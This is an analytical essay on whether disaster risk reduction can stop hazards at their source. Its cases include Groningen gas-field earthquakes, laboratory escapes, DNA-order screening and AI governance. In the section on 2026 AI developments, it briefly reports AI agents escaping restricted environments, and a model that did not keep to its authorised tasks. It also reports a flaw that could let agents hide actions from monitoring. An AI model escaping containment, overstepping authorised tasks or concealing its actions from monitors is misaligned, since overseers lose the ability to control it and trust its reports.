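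The rules for the original list help to explain why. A hazard had to be able to affect a community, have a measurable extent in space and time, and be something people could take measures against. The compilers left out underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change, and complex human activities that didn't correspond to one hazard or a small set of them. AI, which can give rise to many different hazards, seems to fall under both exclusions. These rules make sense for a reference work that statistical offices use to record losses, but they also make a danger less likely to be listed the further upstream it starts.

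### What the targets measure

Those who think the choice is real reply that practice matters more than definitions. Governments agreed on seven global targets at Sendai, and 38 indicators track progress towards them.

| Target | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A | Deaths from disasters |
| B | People affected |
| C | Direct economic loss, relative to world output |
| D | Damage to critical infrastructure and disruption of basic services |
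| E | Countries with national and local strategies for reducing disaster risk |
| F | International support for developing countries |
| G | Access to early warning systems and information about risk |

None of the targets measures an activity that produces hazards, such as the number of laboratories that alter dangerous viruses or the quantity of toxic gas in storage. The first four measure losses. Fewer hazards should eventually mean fewer losses, so a defender of the targets could say that they indirectly reward prevention at the source.

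Measuring progress by death counts works for frequent disasters but not for rare ones. Suppose a laboratory has a 1% chance each year of leaking a virus that would kill a million people. Closing it saves 10,000 lives a year on average. But there is a 90% chance that the laboratory would not leak in ten years even if it stayed open, and then closing it would not change the death count. A government that wanted to improve its figures would do better to spend the money on flood warnings.

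Target E leaves more room for prevention at the source, because a national strategy could include limits on laboratories or AI developers, but few governments have used it that way. At a 2023 UN meeting on the midterm review, Stauffer reported that his institute had analysed every national report submitted to the review and found that almost none mentioned technological risk. He thought the existing framework was sufficient but governments weren't carrying it out. He added that governments and international organisations change their budgets only in response to disasters, which is a poor basis for preventing a kind that has never happened.

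The framework expires in 2030, and governments could set different targets in a successor. IRDR (2026), an international research programme on disaster risk, expects negotiations to start in 2027 and notes that any new framework will need broad political consensus. A target on laboratories or AI would therefore need the support of the countries with the most laboratories and AI development.

### Who has power over the source

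A disaster agency can usually order an evacuation and advise on building codes, but it usually can't revoke a laboratory's licence or tell a company not to train a model. In 2011, two research groups separately made strains of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily between mammals than the natural virus. Stauffer and colleagues cite this as a case of technology advancing faster than its governance. Funders, journal editors, biosecurity advisers and the researchers themselves argued over whether to publish the work and whether to continue it, and no disaster agency had a decisive part in the debate.

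Whether disaster risk reduction covers AI is less settled. Duncan Cass-Beggs, formerly head of strategic foresight at the OECD, told the 2023 meeting that AI risk has no "obvious home" in governments or the UN, and that the departments most involved with AI are usually trying to promote it. He wanted disaster specialists to speak up. India's representative, Pramod Kumar Mishra, was more cautious, comparing AI to nuclear energy and the internet and asking whether officials wanted to create a fear that it could destroy the world or to encourage AI. Some governments have since passed AI laws, but they have mostly made technology and market regulators responsible for them.

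*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp 2024, first published in 2020) maps the treaties and organisations that deal with eight global hazards and two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. Rhodes and Kemp found that nuclear weapons, climate change, and biological and chemical weapons each have their own cluster of treaties and institutions. They judged the governance of vulnerabilities "far less developed". For example, they found no binding international rules on inequality, only a development goal with vague targets. They also said that UNDRR and Sendai focus on natural hazards below the scale of a global catastrophe, and called their mandate to reduce larger risks questionable.

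Sundaram and Mani (2025) similarly found that institutions govern hazards one at a time and may not realise that something in their remit could become a global catastrophe. UNDRR and the International Science Council commissioned their review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*.

This evidence undermines the claim that disaster risk reduction already includes prevention at the source, since other bodies do nearly all of that prevention. But it also gives disaster specialists a reason to keep working on vulnerability. If major hazards each have their own treaty and nobody works to reduce the vulnerabilities common to them all, another organisation might contribute most by doing so.

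That reasoning assumes that the treaties work, and Rhodes and Kemp doubt it. Around 2019, the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had about 500 staff, a budget of around €70 million a year and a system of inspections. The convention against biological weapons had a support unit of three people and no means of checking compliance. No international law directly governed AI more capable than people. A hazard can have its own treaty and almost nobody to enforce it, so disaster agencies can't assume that someone else is controlling it at its source.

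### Groningen: earthquakes with an off switch

The earthquakes in the Dutch province of Groningen could have been stopped at their source, so they are a good test of both positions.

The Groningen gas field, discovered in 1959, is one of the largest in the world. Its gas is in sandstone about three kilometres down. Extracting it lowers the pressure in the rock, which compacts under the weight above and makes old faults slip. The resulting earthquakes, which began around 1990, are small compared with those in Chile or Haiti, but they are shallow, the soil is soft, and builders had not designed the region's brick houses for earthquakes. The operator, NAM, a joint venture of Shell and ExxonMobil, at first denied that extraction was causing them, then accepted the link in 1993. Experts expected only light damage.

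On 16 August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 quake struck near the village of Huizinge, the strongest the field had produced. In January 2013 the mining regulator, the State Supervision of Mines, concluded that stronger quakes were possible and that the number of quakes depended on how much gas NAM extracted. It advised cutting production as quickly and as far as was realistic. The minister of economic affairs, Henk Kamp, ordered more studies first, and NAM extracted more gas in 2013 than in 2012.

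| Year | Gas produced (billion cubic metres, approximate) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 48 | Huizinge quake |
| 2013 | 54 | Regulator advises a cut; minister orders studies |
| 2014 | 42 | Minister caps production and restricts the worst-affected area |
| 2015 | 28 | Dutch Safety Board publishes its findings; the highest administrative court overturns the minister's production decision |
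| 2017 | 24 | Further cuts |
| 2018 | 20 | Quake of magnitude 3.4 at Zeerijp; government decides to end production |
| 2023 | Under 3 | Parliamentary inquiry reports; production stops on 1 October |

In 2024 parliament passed a law that closed the field for good. More than ten years had gone by since the regulator's advice.

Meanwhile the government and NAM worked to reduce vulnerability. NAM committed €100 million to strengthening buildings in 2013, and a package worth about €1.2 billion over five years followed in 2014. The programme eventually covered about 27,000 buildings and was still far from finished when gas extraction stopped. By then owners and authorities had demolished some 3,300 buildings, and tens of thousands of homes had damage. No quake has killed anyone directly, but many residents spent years living in houses they believed were unsafe and arguing with a succession of agencies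 over cracks.

Once the government decided to act on the source, cutting production was faster than strengthening houses. Production fell by almost half between 2013 and 2015, while the strengthening programme had hardly begun. NAM could close a well in a day, whereas engineers had to inspect each house, design a repair and find its occupants somewhere to live. The two measures also interfered with each other. Engineers used the shaking they expected to decide which houses needed strengthening, so every cut in production changed the list. After deciding in 2018 to end production, the government paused part of the strengthening programme, so some residents who had already heard that their homes were unsafe had to wait.

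Action at the source came late partly because of who controlled gas production. NAM drew up the production plans, and the minister of economic affairs, who was also responsible for the country's energy supply, approved them. Gas brought the treasury about €15 billion in 2013. The regulator could only advise the minister on total production. Mayors and emergency services could plan for collapsed buildings but couldn't close a well, and residents could do little more than file claims. The Dutch Safety Board found in 2015 that residents' safety had played no part in decisions about the field until 2013.

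The committee of inquiry, led by Tom van der Lee, concluded in its report *Groningers before gas* (2023) that the state and the companies had structurally ignored the region's interests. It estimated that the field had earned the state about €363 billion and Shell and ExxonMobil €66 billion. In response, the government promised the region €22 billion over 30 years, about 6% of the state's earnings.

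Money explains only part of the delay. Millions of boilers and cookers in the Netherlands, Germany, Belgium and France could burn only low-energy gas like Groningen's. Closing the field at once in 2013 would have left homes without heating, and replacing the gas meant mixing nitrogen into imports and converting appliances abroad. But this dependence can't explain why production rose in 2013, or how quickly it was cut once courts and public anger forced action.

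Supporters of the "false choice" view can fairly claim Groningen as an example. The quakes came from a human activity, cutting production was prevention in the UN's sense, and the Dutch government ended up both cutting production and reducing vulnerability, as a textbook on disaster risk would have recommended. Their opponents can answer that the Netherlands had adopted the Sendai Framework in 2015, and that its broad definitions did not lead to any wells being closed. The people responsible for protecting residents had no authority over the gas, and those with that authority had other priorities. This division of authority seems more important than the definitions, because a field can include prevention at the source in its definitions even if no one in the field can carry it out.

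Groningen was also an easy case in several ways. One state had legal authority over one operator, the location of the gas was known, and hundreds of small quakes gave warning before anyone died. A government worried about a laboratory abroad, or about dozens of AI developers in competing countries, would lack the first two advantages and perhaps the third.

Earthquakes have continued since gas extraction stopped because pressure in the rock is still evening out. Seismologists expect them to continue for years, so the houses still need strengthening.

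## Whether engineered pathogens and advanced AI can be stopped at the source

Governments, funders and companies have already tried to control dangerous biological research and advanced AI at their source, so there is a record to judge. Unlike the Dutch government at Groningen, they have to deal with more than one producer, and some are in other countries.

### Escapes from laboratories

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, fell ill with smallpox and died a month later. The last natural case had been in Somalia the previous October. Parker worked on the floor above a laboratory that kept the virus, and a government inquiry concluded that it had come from there, though nobody has established how it reached her. Her mother also caught the disease but survived. Five years earlier, an assistant at a London laboratory had caught smallpox and gone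 into an ordinary hospital ward, where two people visiting the next patient caught it and died.

SARS, a lung disease that killed almost 800 people in 2002 and 2003, gives a better idea of how often containment fails. In July 2003 the World Health Organization announced that the epidemic was over. Within ten months, researchers had caught the virus in laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing. The researchers in Singapore and Taipei infected nobody else. In Beijing, staff had handled virus that they wrongly believed was dead, and the disease spread to nurses and relatives. Nine people there fell ill, and the mother of one researcher died.

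The US Defense Department made a similar mistake with anthrax, shipping live bacteria to laboratories in several states and other countries for years, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*.

None of these escapes became a global catastrophe, because health workers traced the contacts or because the microbe did not spread between people. In terms of the three-layer model, prevention failed and response worked. The one possible exception is an influenza virus that spread worldwide from 1977. Its genes closely matched strains from around 1950, which suggests that it came from a frozen sample, through a laboratory accident or a badly made vaccine, but nobody has proved it. A virus engineered to spread faster, or before symptoms appeared, would be harder to contain than smallpox or SARS.

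Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, since no international body counts how many laboratories work with each pathogen or requires them to report accidents. A hypothetical example shows why the number of laboratories matters. Suppose 50 laboratories hold a dangerous virus and each has a 0.2% chance a year of an escape that starts an outbreak. The chance of at least one outbreak in ten years is about 63%, compared with about 10% if only five laboratories hold the virus. Making all 50 laboratories ten times safer would reduce the risk by the same amount, but an inspector can check that a laboratory has closed much more easily than that its staff have become more careful.

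Smallpox is the best precedent for reducing the number of laboratories that hold a dangerous pathogen. Dozens held the virus in the mid-1970s. After Janet Parker died of smallpox in 1978, the World Health Organization pressed them harder to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and since 1984 only two sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, have officially kept the virus. Neither has had a known escape. This worked because smallpox no longer occurred outside laboratories, so a laboratory that gave up its samples could not collect new ones from patients.

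The same history shows the limits of trusting governments. The Soviet Union, which kept one of the two official stocks, secretly continued a biological weapons programme that it had promised by treaty to end. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later showed that the victims had been downwind of the plant, as the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts. States that hide such programmes also hide their accidents, so the public record probably understates how often containment fails.

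### Rules for risky research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new ability. Much of it is routine, and the arguments are about the small part that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people, such as the bird flu experiments of 2011. The US government pays for most of the relevant American research, so it has controlled this work mainly by attaching conditions to its funding.

A May 2024 policy directed research institutions and funding agencies to review two kinds of project before work began: research on listed pathogens and toxins whose results could easily be misused, and work likely to produce a pathogen with greater pandemic potential. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and directed officials to replace the policy.

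According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the order defined such research as work that makes a disease-causing agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible. It covered only work whose results could have significant consequences for society. It also asked for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not addressed.

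The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, over a year later. In it, the U.S. government says that some research "should not be undertaken domestically or abroad in any circumstance". Agencies may no longer fund dangerous gain-of-function research, and they must review and report on other life sciences research more closely, with independent assessments of some projects (NIH, *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The policy also restricts "international research of concern". Reviewers now have to consider what the research could lead to, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026).

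A list is easy to apply but misses anything new, a serious fault when the worry is microbes that do not exist yet. A test based on consequences can catch them, but two committees may judge the same experiment differently, and cautious institutions may drop useful work. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. If they are right, a control at the source has made people more vulnerable. How much more depends on whether the banned experiments would have produced vaccines or warnings that researchers could not get in safer ways, which virologists have disagreed about since 2011.

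Privately funded research is the larger gap in oversight. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A company or a rich individual can therefore do research that a university may not, as long as no other law forbids it. American agencies also cannot use funding conditions to restrict foreign laboratories that take no American money.

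### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA suppliers that screen their orders compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it matches, their staff check whether the buyer is a legitimate researcher with a reason to order it. They then fill the order, ask for more information or refuse, and may tell the police.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, explains why DNA orders are an attractive point at which to stop someone from making a pathogen. An order for DNA shows both who is buying and what they want to make, whereas an order for pipettes shows only the buyer. IFP and its partners compared more than 200 other points at which the process might be interrupted and found none as promising. Only about 200 suppliers in the world sell gene-length DNA.

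Some suppliers of synthetic DNA began screening orders voluntarily in the early 2000s, and the largest formed a consortium with a common protocol in 2009. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Other suppliers never joined the consortium. IFP attributes this mainly to incentives, because a supplier that screens pays for checks that benefit everyone else, while competitors that don't screen save the money. The danger also seems remote to a small firm, since nobody is known to have built a weapon from synthetic DNA. Checking buyers is the expensive part, though one study put the cost at $1.18 per customer with AI, compared with $14.04 with a human reviewer.

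The screening system has done badly in tests. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two colleagues sent 38 companies disguised orders for parts of a dangerous regulated virus. Thirty-six were willing to supply them. Twelve of the companies belonged to the consortium, which replied that the test was misleading because its members knew that the orders came from prominent laboratories and had correctly screened both the sequences and the customer.

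The reply is partly persuasive, since checking the buyer is half of the system. It is less reassuring when a dangerous person works at a respected institution. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. IFP adds that several unpublished studies, done with industry and government, support the general finding that screening is inadequate.

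In a second test, published in October 2025, a team that included scientists from Microsoft and two DNA suppliers used AI to redesign harmful proteins, and some of the designs got past some of the screening software. After the team helped write a patch, the software flagged all but 3%. The test was done only on computers, so it did not show that the redesigned proteins would work. The results do mean that somebody has to keep paying for updates to the software.

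The United States has twice tried to make screening of synthetic DNA orders compulsory for scientists with federal grants. A 2024 framework would have required them to buy only from suppliers that declared they were screening. An executive order in May 2025 withdrew the framework and set an August 2025 deadline for a new version. No new version had appeared by June 2026, and Epstein and colleagues reported that researchers were confused about which rules applied.

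The new version appeared on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, it differs from the old one in four main ways:

- Government testers will check the screening software and the suppliers, who previously vouched for themselves.
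- Verified screening services must report suspicious orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
- Benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- Grant holders who break the rules can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a future president could revise it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to write the standards and test the software, will do so only as far as its funding allows.

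According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Esvelt welcomed the policy but thought some of its key wording was too vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can make a pathogen more dangerous without ordering synthetic DNA, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

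Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. The Senate bill would require every company that sells synthetic DNA or DNA synthesis machines in the United States to screen orders, whoever the buyer is. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked for such a law. Industries rarely ask for regulation, but these manufacturers already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't.

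### Why AI might be controllable, and why it might leak

Training one of the most capable AI systems takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can afford them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain why this makes computing power a good point of control. Large data centres are hard to hide, inspectors can count the chips, and sellers can refuse to supply them. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Biologists' equipment, by contrast, is in thousands of ordinary laboratories.

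Those controls apply to training, but a finished model runs on far less hardware, and some developers publish their models' files. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that these open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Developers cannot recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards.

Four months is short compared with the time defences take. In the earlier example of an adaptation period, people were exposed for three months when a capability took a year to spread. If it spread in four months, they would be exposed for 11 months. Staged release by one careful company gains little time if another publishes a similar model a few months later.

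The estimate averages over many abilities, so open models might be further behind, or closer, in the skills that matter for an attack. It also leaves out any system that a company keeps for its own use, so the true lag could be longer. Developers of open models learn partly from the leading closed ones, so if progress on closed models slowed, progress on open models might slow too.

ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that Chinese developers publish more of their models than American ones do, which makes those models harder to govern through built-in safeguards. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which has made large training runs there more expensive. But the size of the lag suggests that the restrictions have not kept strong models out of general circulation.

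### What AI companies and governments did in 2026

OpenAI is the clearest example of a developer stopping itself. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company paused part of its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety work. It paused again in September. Both pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got out of their restricted environments. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

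The pauses were short. The one in August lasted about two weeks for most of the affected training, and OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said it had cut off internet access, used teams of AI agents to look for ways out, and fixed the flaws they found. On 22 October two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs.

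This is evidence that a company will give up time and revenue when its own systems alarm it. But OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. A company can also learn more from a short pause than it loses, as long as it expects to keep its lead. A year-long pause while a rival caught up would be a much harder test.

Anthropic's earlier safety policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under a new version adopted in February, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is that if careful developers stop alone, careless ones set the pace. That may be correct, but if every company reasons this way, none will stop.

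Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to get around this in September with an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The first is the only step a company can take without its rivals. It would help outsiders judge whether a pause was needed, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pause.

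Governments have added one binding instrument, the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. It can demand documents, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act mostly applies once a company puts a model on the market, so it is a weaker control on systems that a company trains and uses internally.

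In the United States, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee in each company. These provisions do not limit how capable a system may become, so even full compliance would make the companies easier to supervise without stopping the hazard at its source.

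### The weakest participant

The economist Jack Hirshleifer described the underlying difficulty in his 1983 paper *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He imagined a low, round island where each family owns a wedge of land and builds the sea wall along its own stretch of coast. In a storm, the sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods everybody, so the island's protection equals the smallest contribution, however high the other walls are. He contrasted this with a "best-shot" good, for which only the largest contribution counts. For example, one successful asteroid deflection would protect the whole world.

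Scott Barrett applied the distinction to international agreements in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Eradicating smallpox depended on the last country to have it, which gave rich countries a reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. A ban on making a particular pathogen or AI system similarly depends on every country, because one that permits the work can produce a hazard that reaches all the others. If ten countries each have a 95% chance of applying a control properly, the chance that all ten do is 60%. Adding an eleventh with a 50% chance lowers it to 30%. A country that strengthens its own hospitals or software gets most of the benefit whatever the others do.

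On Hirshleifer's island, a family that neglects its wall floods along with everyone else, so each family has a good reason to build as high as its neighbours. An AI developer that ignores a pause, however, may profit from doing so. The invented figures in the table below show one company's gain or loss, counting both its profits and its share of the danger.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
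| Company pauses | −2 | −10 |
| Company continues | 0 | −5 |

The company does better by continuing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and each ends up at −5, although both would prefer the −2 they would get if both paused. A penalty of more than 5 for continuing would change that, as long as it applied to both and somebody could detect cheating.

The figures also depend on the danger itself. If continuing alone brought the company almost no profit and exposed it to the same disaster, the 0 would become −4, and a company that trusted its rival would pause. This is roughly the case for mirror-image bacteria, which offer little profit, and it helps to explain why scientists who had worked towards them could agree to stop. AI companies and their governments expect large gains from being first, and they disagree about how dangerous continuing is. An agreement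 on AI therefore needs more enforcement than one on mirror bacteria, but so far it has less than ordinary commercial law does.

Analysts disagree about how much one lax supplier can undermine DNA screening. ChinaTalk argues that it can defeat the whole system. IFP thinks this overstates the problem, and cites LoJack, a hidden transmitter that let police trace stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that adopted it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which. Similarly, if criminals can't tell which suppliers screen, they may give up or get caught.

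The argument depends heavily on what happens after a refusal. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, and those suppliers catch 90% of the dangerous ones. A dangerous order sent to a random supplier then has a 28% chance of going through. Someone who could retry without consequences would have an 81% chance of succeeding within five attempts. If the first refusal led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 28%. The reporting rules in the November policy may therefore matter as much as the screening. Terrorists may also care less about arrest than car thieves do, and they need to succeed only once.

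In IFP's model, screening achieves almost nothing at low coverage, and its benefit rises quickly only once more than 50–60% of suppliers screen. IFP's target is 80%. By its count, 25% of gene-length suppliers are in the United States, 11% in the EU and 33% in China. Compulsory screening in the United States and EU would cover 36% of suppliers, plus any others that screen voluntarily. Adding China would raise this to 69%. China's participation is therefore close to essential, though securing it is a much smaller task than getting every country to agree.

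The November policy may also undermine the secrecy that IFP's argument depends on. Scientists with federal grants have to buy from certified suppliers, so they must be able to find out which suppliers are certified, and anyone else can find out too. IFP warned against public lists for this reason and prefers national laws, under which a buyer has to assume that every supplier in the country may screen.

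A large market can extend its rules abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) expects that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep access to American customers (*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*), and IFP spoke to a German supplier that had improved its screening for that reason. Britain has issued voluntary guidance, while the EU and New Zealand are considering laws. But according to *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, the main means of enforcement in most countries is still export control, which punishes suppliers only for sending dangerous sequences abroad without a licence.

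### Signs that control is holding

The record supports controls that limit dangerous work on pathogens to fewer people, but gives no reason to expect them to stop every release. Smallpox stocks went from dozens of laboratories to two, but SARS escaped from well-run laboratories three times in under a year. Screening DNA orders should deter or catch some attackers once most suppliers take part, but it will do less against a state weapons programme, which can make its own DNA. Governments that rely on these controls still need to be able to contain an outbreak.

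The first good evidence on the new screening rules should come after October 2027, when officials can repeat tests like Esvelt's on certified suppliers. IFP's standard is for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The system would be failing if most suppliers still filled disguised orders, or if Congress left private buyers out and China adopted no requirement. The number of reported laboratory accidents is harder to interpret, because a rise in the first years after reporting became compulsory would probably mean that laboratories had stopped hiding them.

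The 2026 record supports relying on AI delays of weeks or months. Companies have paused for their own reasons, but no government has yet permanently stopped a developer from training a system, and no group of rivals has stopped together under rules that outsiders could check.

If the gap between open and closed models widened while the leading developers kept publishing at their usual pace, that would suggest that control over chips and model files was improving. A shrinking gap would mean that restrictions on a few companies gained even less time. Stronger evidence would be a company keeping to a pause while trailing its rivals, or a requirement that outside evaluators confirm a fault was repaired before training resumed. In October 2026 OpenAI resumed training before METR and Redwood had checked its repairs, and they still had not done so three weeks later.

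## Whether societies can be made less vulnerable to engineered pathogens and advanced AI

Controls at the source will let some hazards through, so the harm also depends on how well people can defend themselves. Bangladesh cut cyclone deaths severalfold, and Chile did the same for earthquakes, but those hazards don't spread from victim to victim or adjust to defences. COVID-19 is a closer test for engineered pathogens because it spread between people and reached almost every country, and some countries had prepared for a pandemic much more thoroughly than others.

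### What COVID-19 showed about preparedness

In October 2019, shortly before the first known cases of Covid-19, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index. It scores countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States and Britain ranked first and second. In 2020, both had more Covid-19 deaths per person than many countries with far lower scores.

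In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, using estimates that correct for unreported infections and deaths. They first calculated what each country's infection rate would have been with the world's average seasonal conditions, population density, income and other factors that a government can't change quickly. They made a similar adjustment to the share of infected people who died. Age alone explained about 47% of the differences between countries in that share. They then looked for links between the adjusted rates and 12 measures of preparedness, seven of health-care capacity and ten social and political conditions.

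Preparedness scores had no meaningful link with infections or with the death rate among the infected, but higher trust was linked to fewer infections. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that the world might have had 12.9% fewer infections if every country had at least as much trust in government as Denmark, where trust is higher than in about three-quarters of countries. The equivalent estimate for trust in other people was 40.3%, with a range of 24% to 51%. These estimates assume that trust caused the difference, which a comparison of countries can't establish. Most of the variation in infection rates remained unexplained.

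Other researchers have found partial support for the scores. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among the major EU countries and Britain, the better-prepared countries had higher death rates early in the pandemic. By the end of 2020 there was no relation, and by July 2021 the better-prepared countries had lower death rates. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, explained the early paradox largely by older populations, earlier outbreaks and deaths that officials had recorded under the wrong cause.

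In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) found that by the end of 2021, high-income countries had recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. After correcting for this undercounting, they found that countries with preparedness scores 10% higher had 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days and 9.1% fewer in the first 300.

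Undercounting can't explain the teams' disagreement, because both used corrected estimates from the same institute. But Ledesma and colleagues studied an earlier stage of the pandemic and used the index's 2021 edition, whose scores may reflect what governments did after the virus arrived. Two team members also had ties to the index. Jennifer Nuzzo helped create it, and Christopher Isaac worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

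*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to reconcile these findings. Among 59 countries, those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When Jang and colleagues compared rich countries only with each other, and emerging economies only with each other, the link mostly disappeared. The scores therefore seem to measure general wealth and competence more than specific pandemic plans.

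Only two of the index's six parts, early detection and "risk environment", had a clear link with lower mortality in 2021. Risk environment, which covers matters such as effective government, inequality and social inclusion, comes close to what Wisner and colleagues would call the root causes of vulnerability. The sample leans towards richer countries because poorer ones often lack complete death records.

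Good general health protects against many hazards, and Bollyky and colleagues found another sign of its importance. They estimated that the death rate among infected people would have been about 11% lower worldwide if every country's average body weight for height had been no higher than that of the leanest quarter of countries.

COVID-19 therefore gives some support to reducing vulnerability, but the effects are modest compared with what protection against an engineered pathogen would require. In an outbreak that doubles every three days, 13.5% fewer cases is equivalent to a delay of about 15 hours. COVID-19 also killed well under 1% of those it infected in most countries. A deadlier virus might frighten people into much greater caution, or it might overwhelm hospitals and keep essential workers at home.

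### Why a vaccine in 100 days may be too late

Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who tested DNA suppliers with disguised orders, sets out a strategy for defending against deadlier outbreaks in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for a Geneva security institute. He argues that within a decade tens of thousands of people could have the skills and information to cause a pandemic. He would use treaties, liability law and DNA screening to delay that, while governments build systems to detect any new pathogen and block nearly all infections. Like Toner's adaptation buffer for AI, the delay gives time to build defences. Vaccines aren't central to his plan because he expects viruses to spread faster than vaccines can be distributed.

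The number of days an outbreak needs to grow from 100 cases to 8 billion, roughly the whole of humanity, depends on its doubling time, *D*:

**days = D × log₂(8,000,000,000 ÷ 100) ≈ 26.3 × D**

With a doubling time of three days, that takes about 79 days. Since 2021 the vaccine fund CEPI has aimed to have a new vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a threat, about a third of the time that the first COVID-19 vaccine took. A vaccine ready in 100 days would still arrive three weeks too late, and the 100 days would start only once somebody had noticed the outbreak.

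The formula ignores growing immunity, which would slow a real outbreak well before it reached everybody. But a virus has spread quickly on this scale before. Esvelt told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. Most adults there had already been vaccinated, though the vaccines protected less well against infection with omicron than with earlier variants.

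Slower spread changes the result a great deal. Suppose each infected person infects four others six days later, so that new infections double every three days. The table shows what happens if masks, cleaner air, testing and staying at home prevent some of those infections from the start.

| Infections prevented | New infections per case | Doubling time | Days until 8 billion cases | Cases by day 100 |
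|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 days | 79 | Everyone |
| 50% | 2 | 6 days | 158 | About 10 million |
| 65% | 1.4 | 12 days | 325 | About 27,000 |
| 80% | 0.8 | None, the outbreak shrinks | Never | A few hundred |

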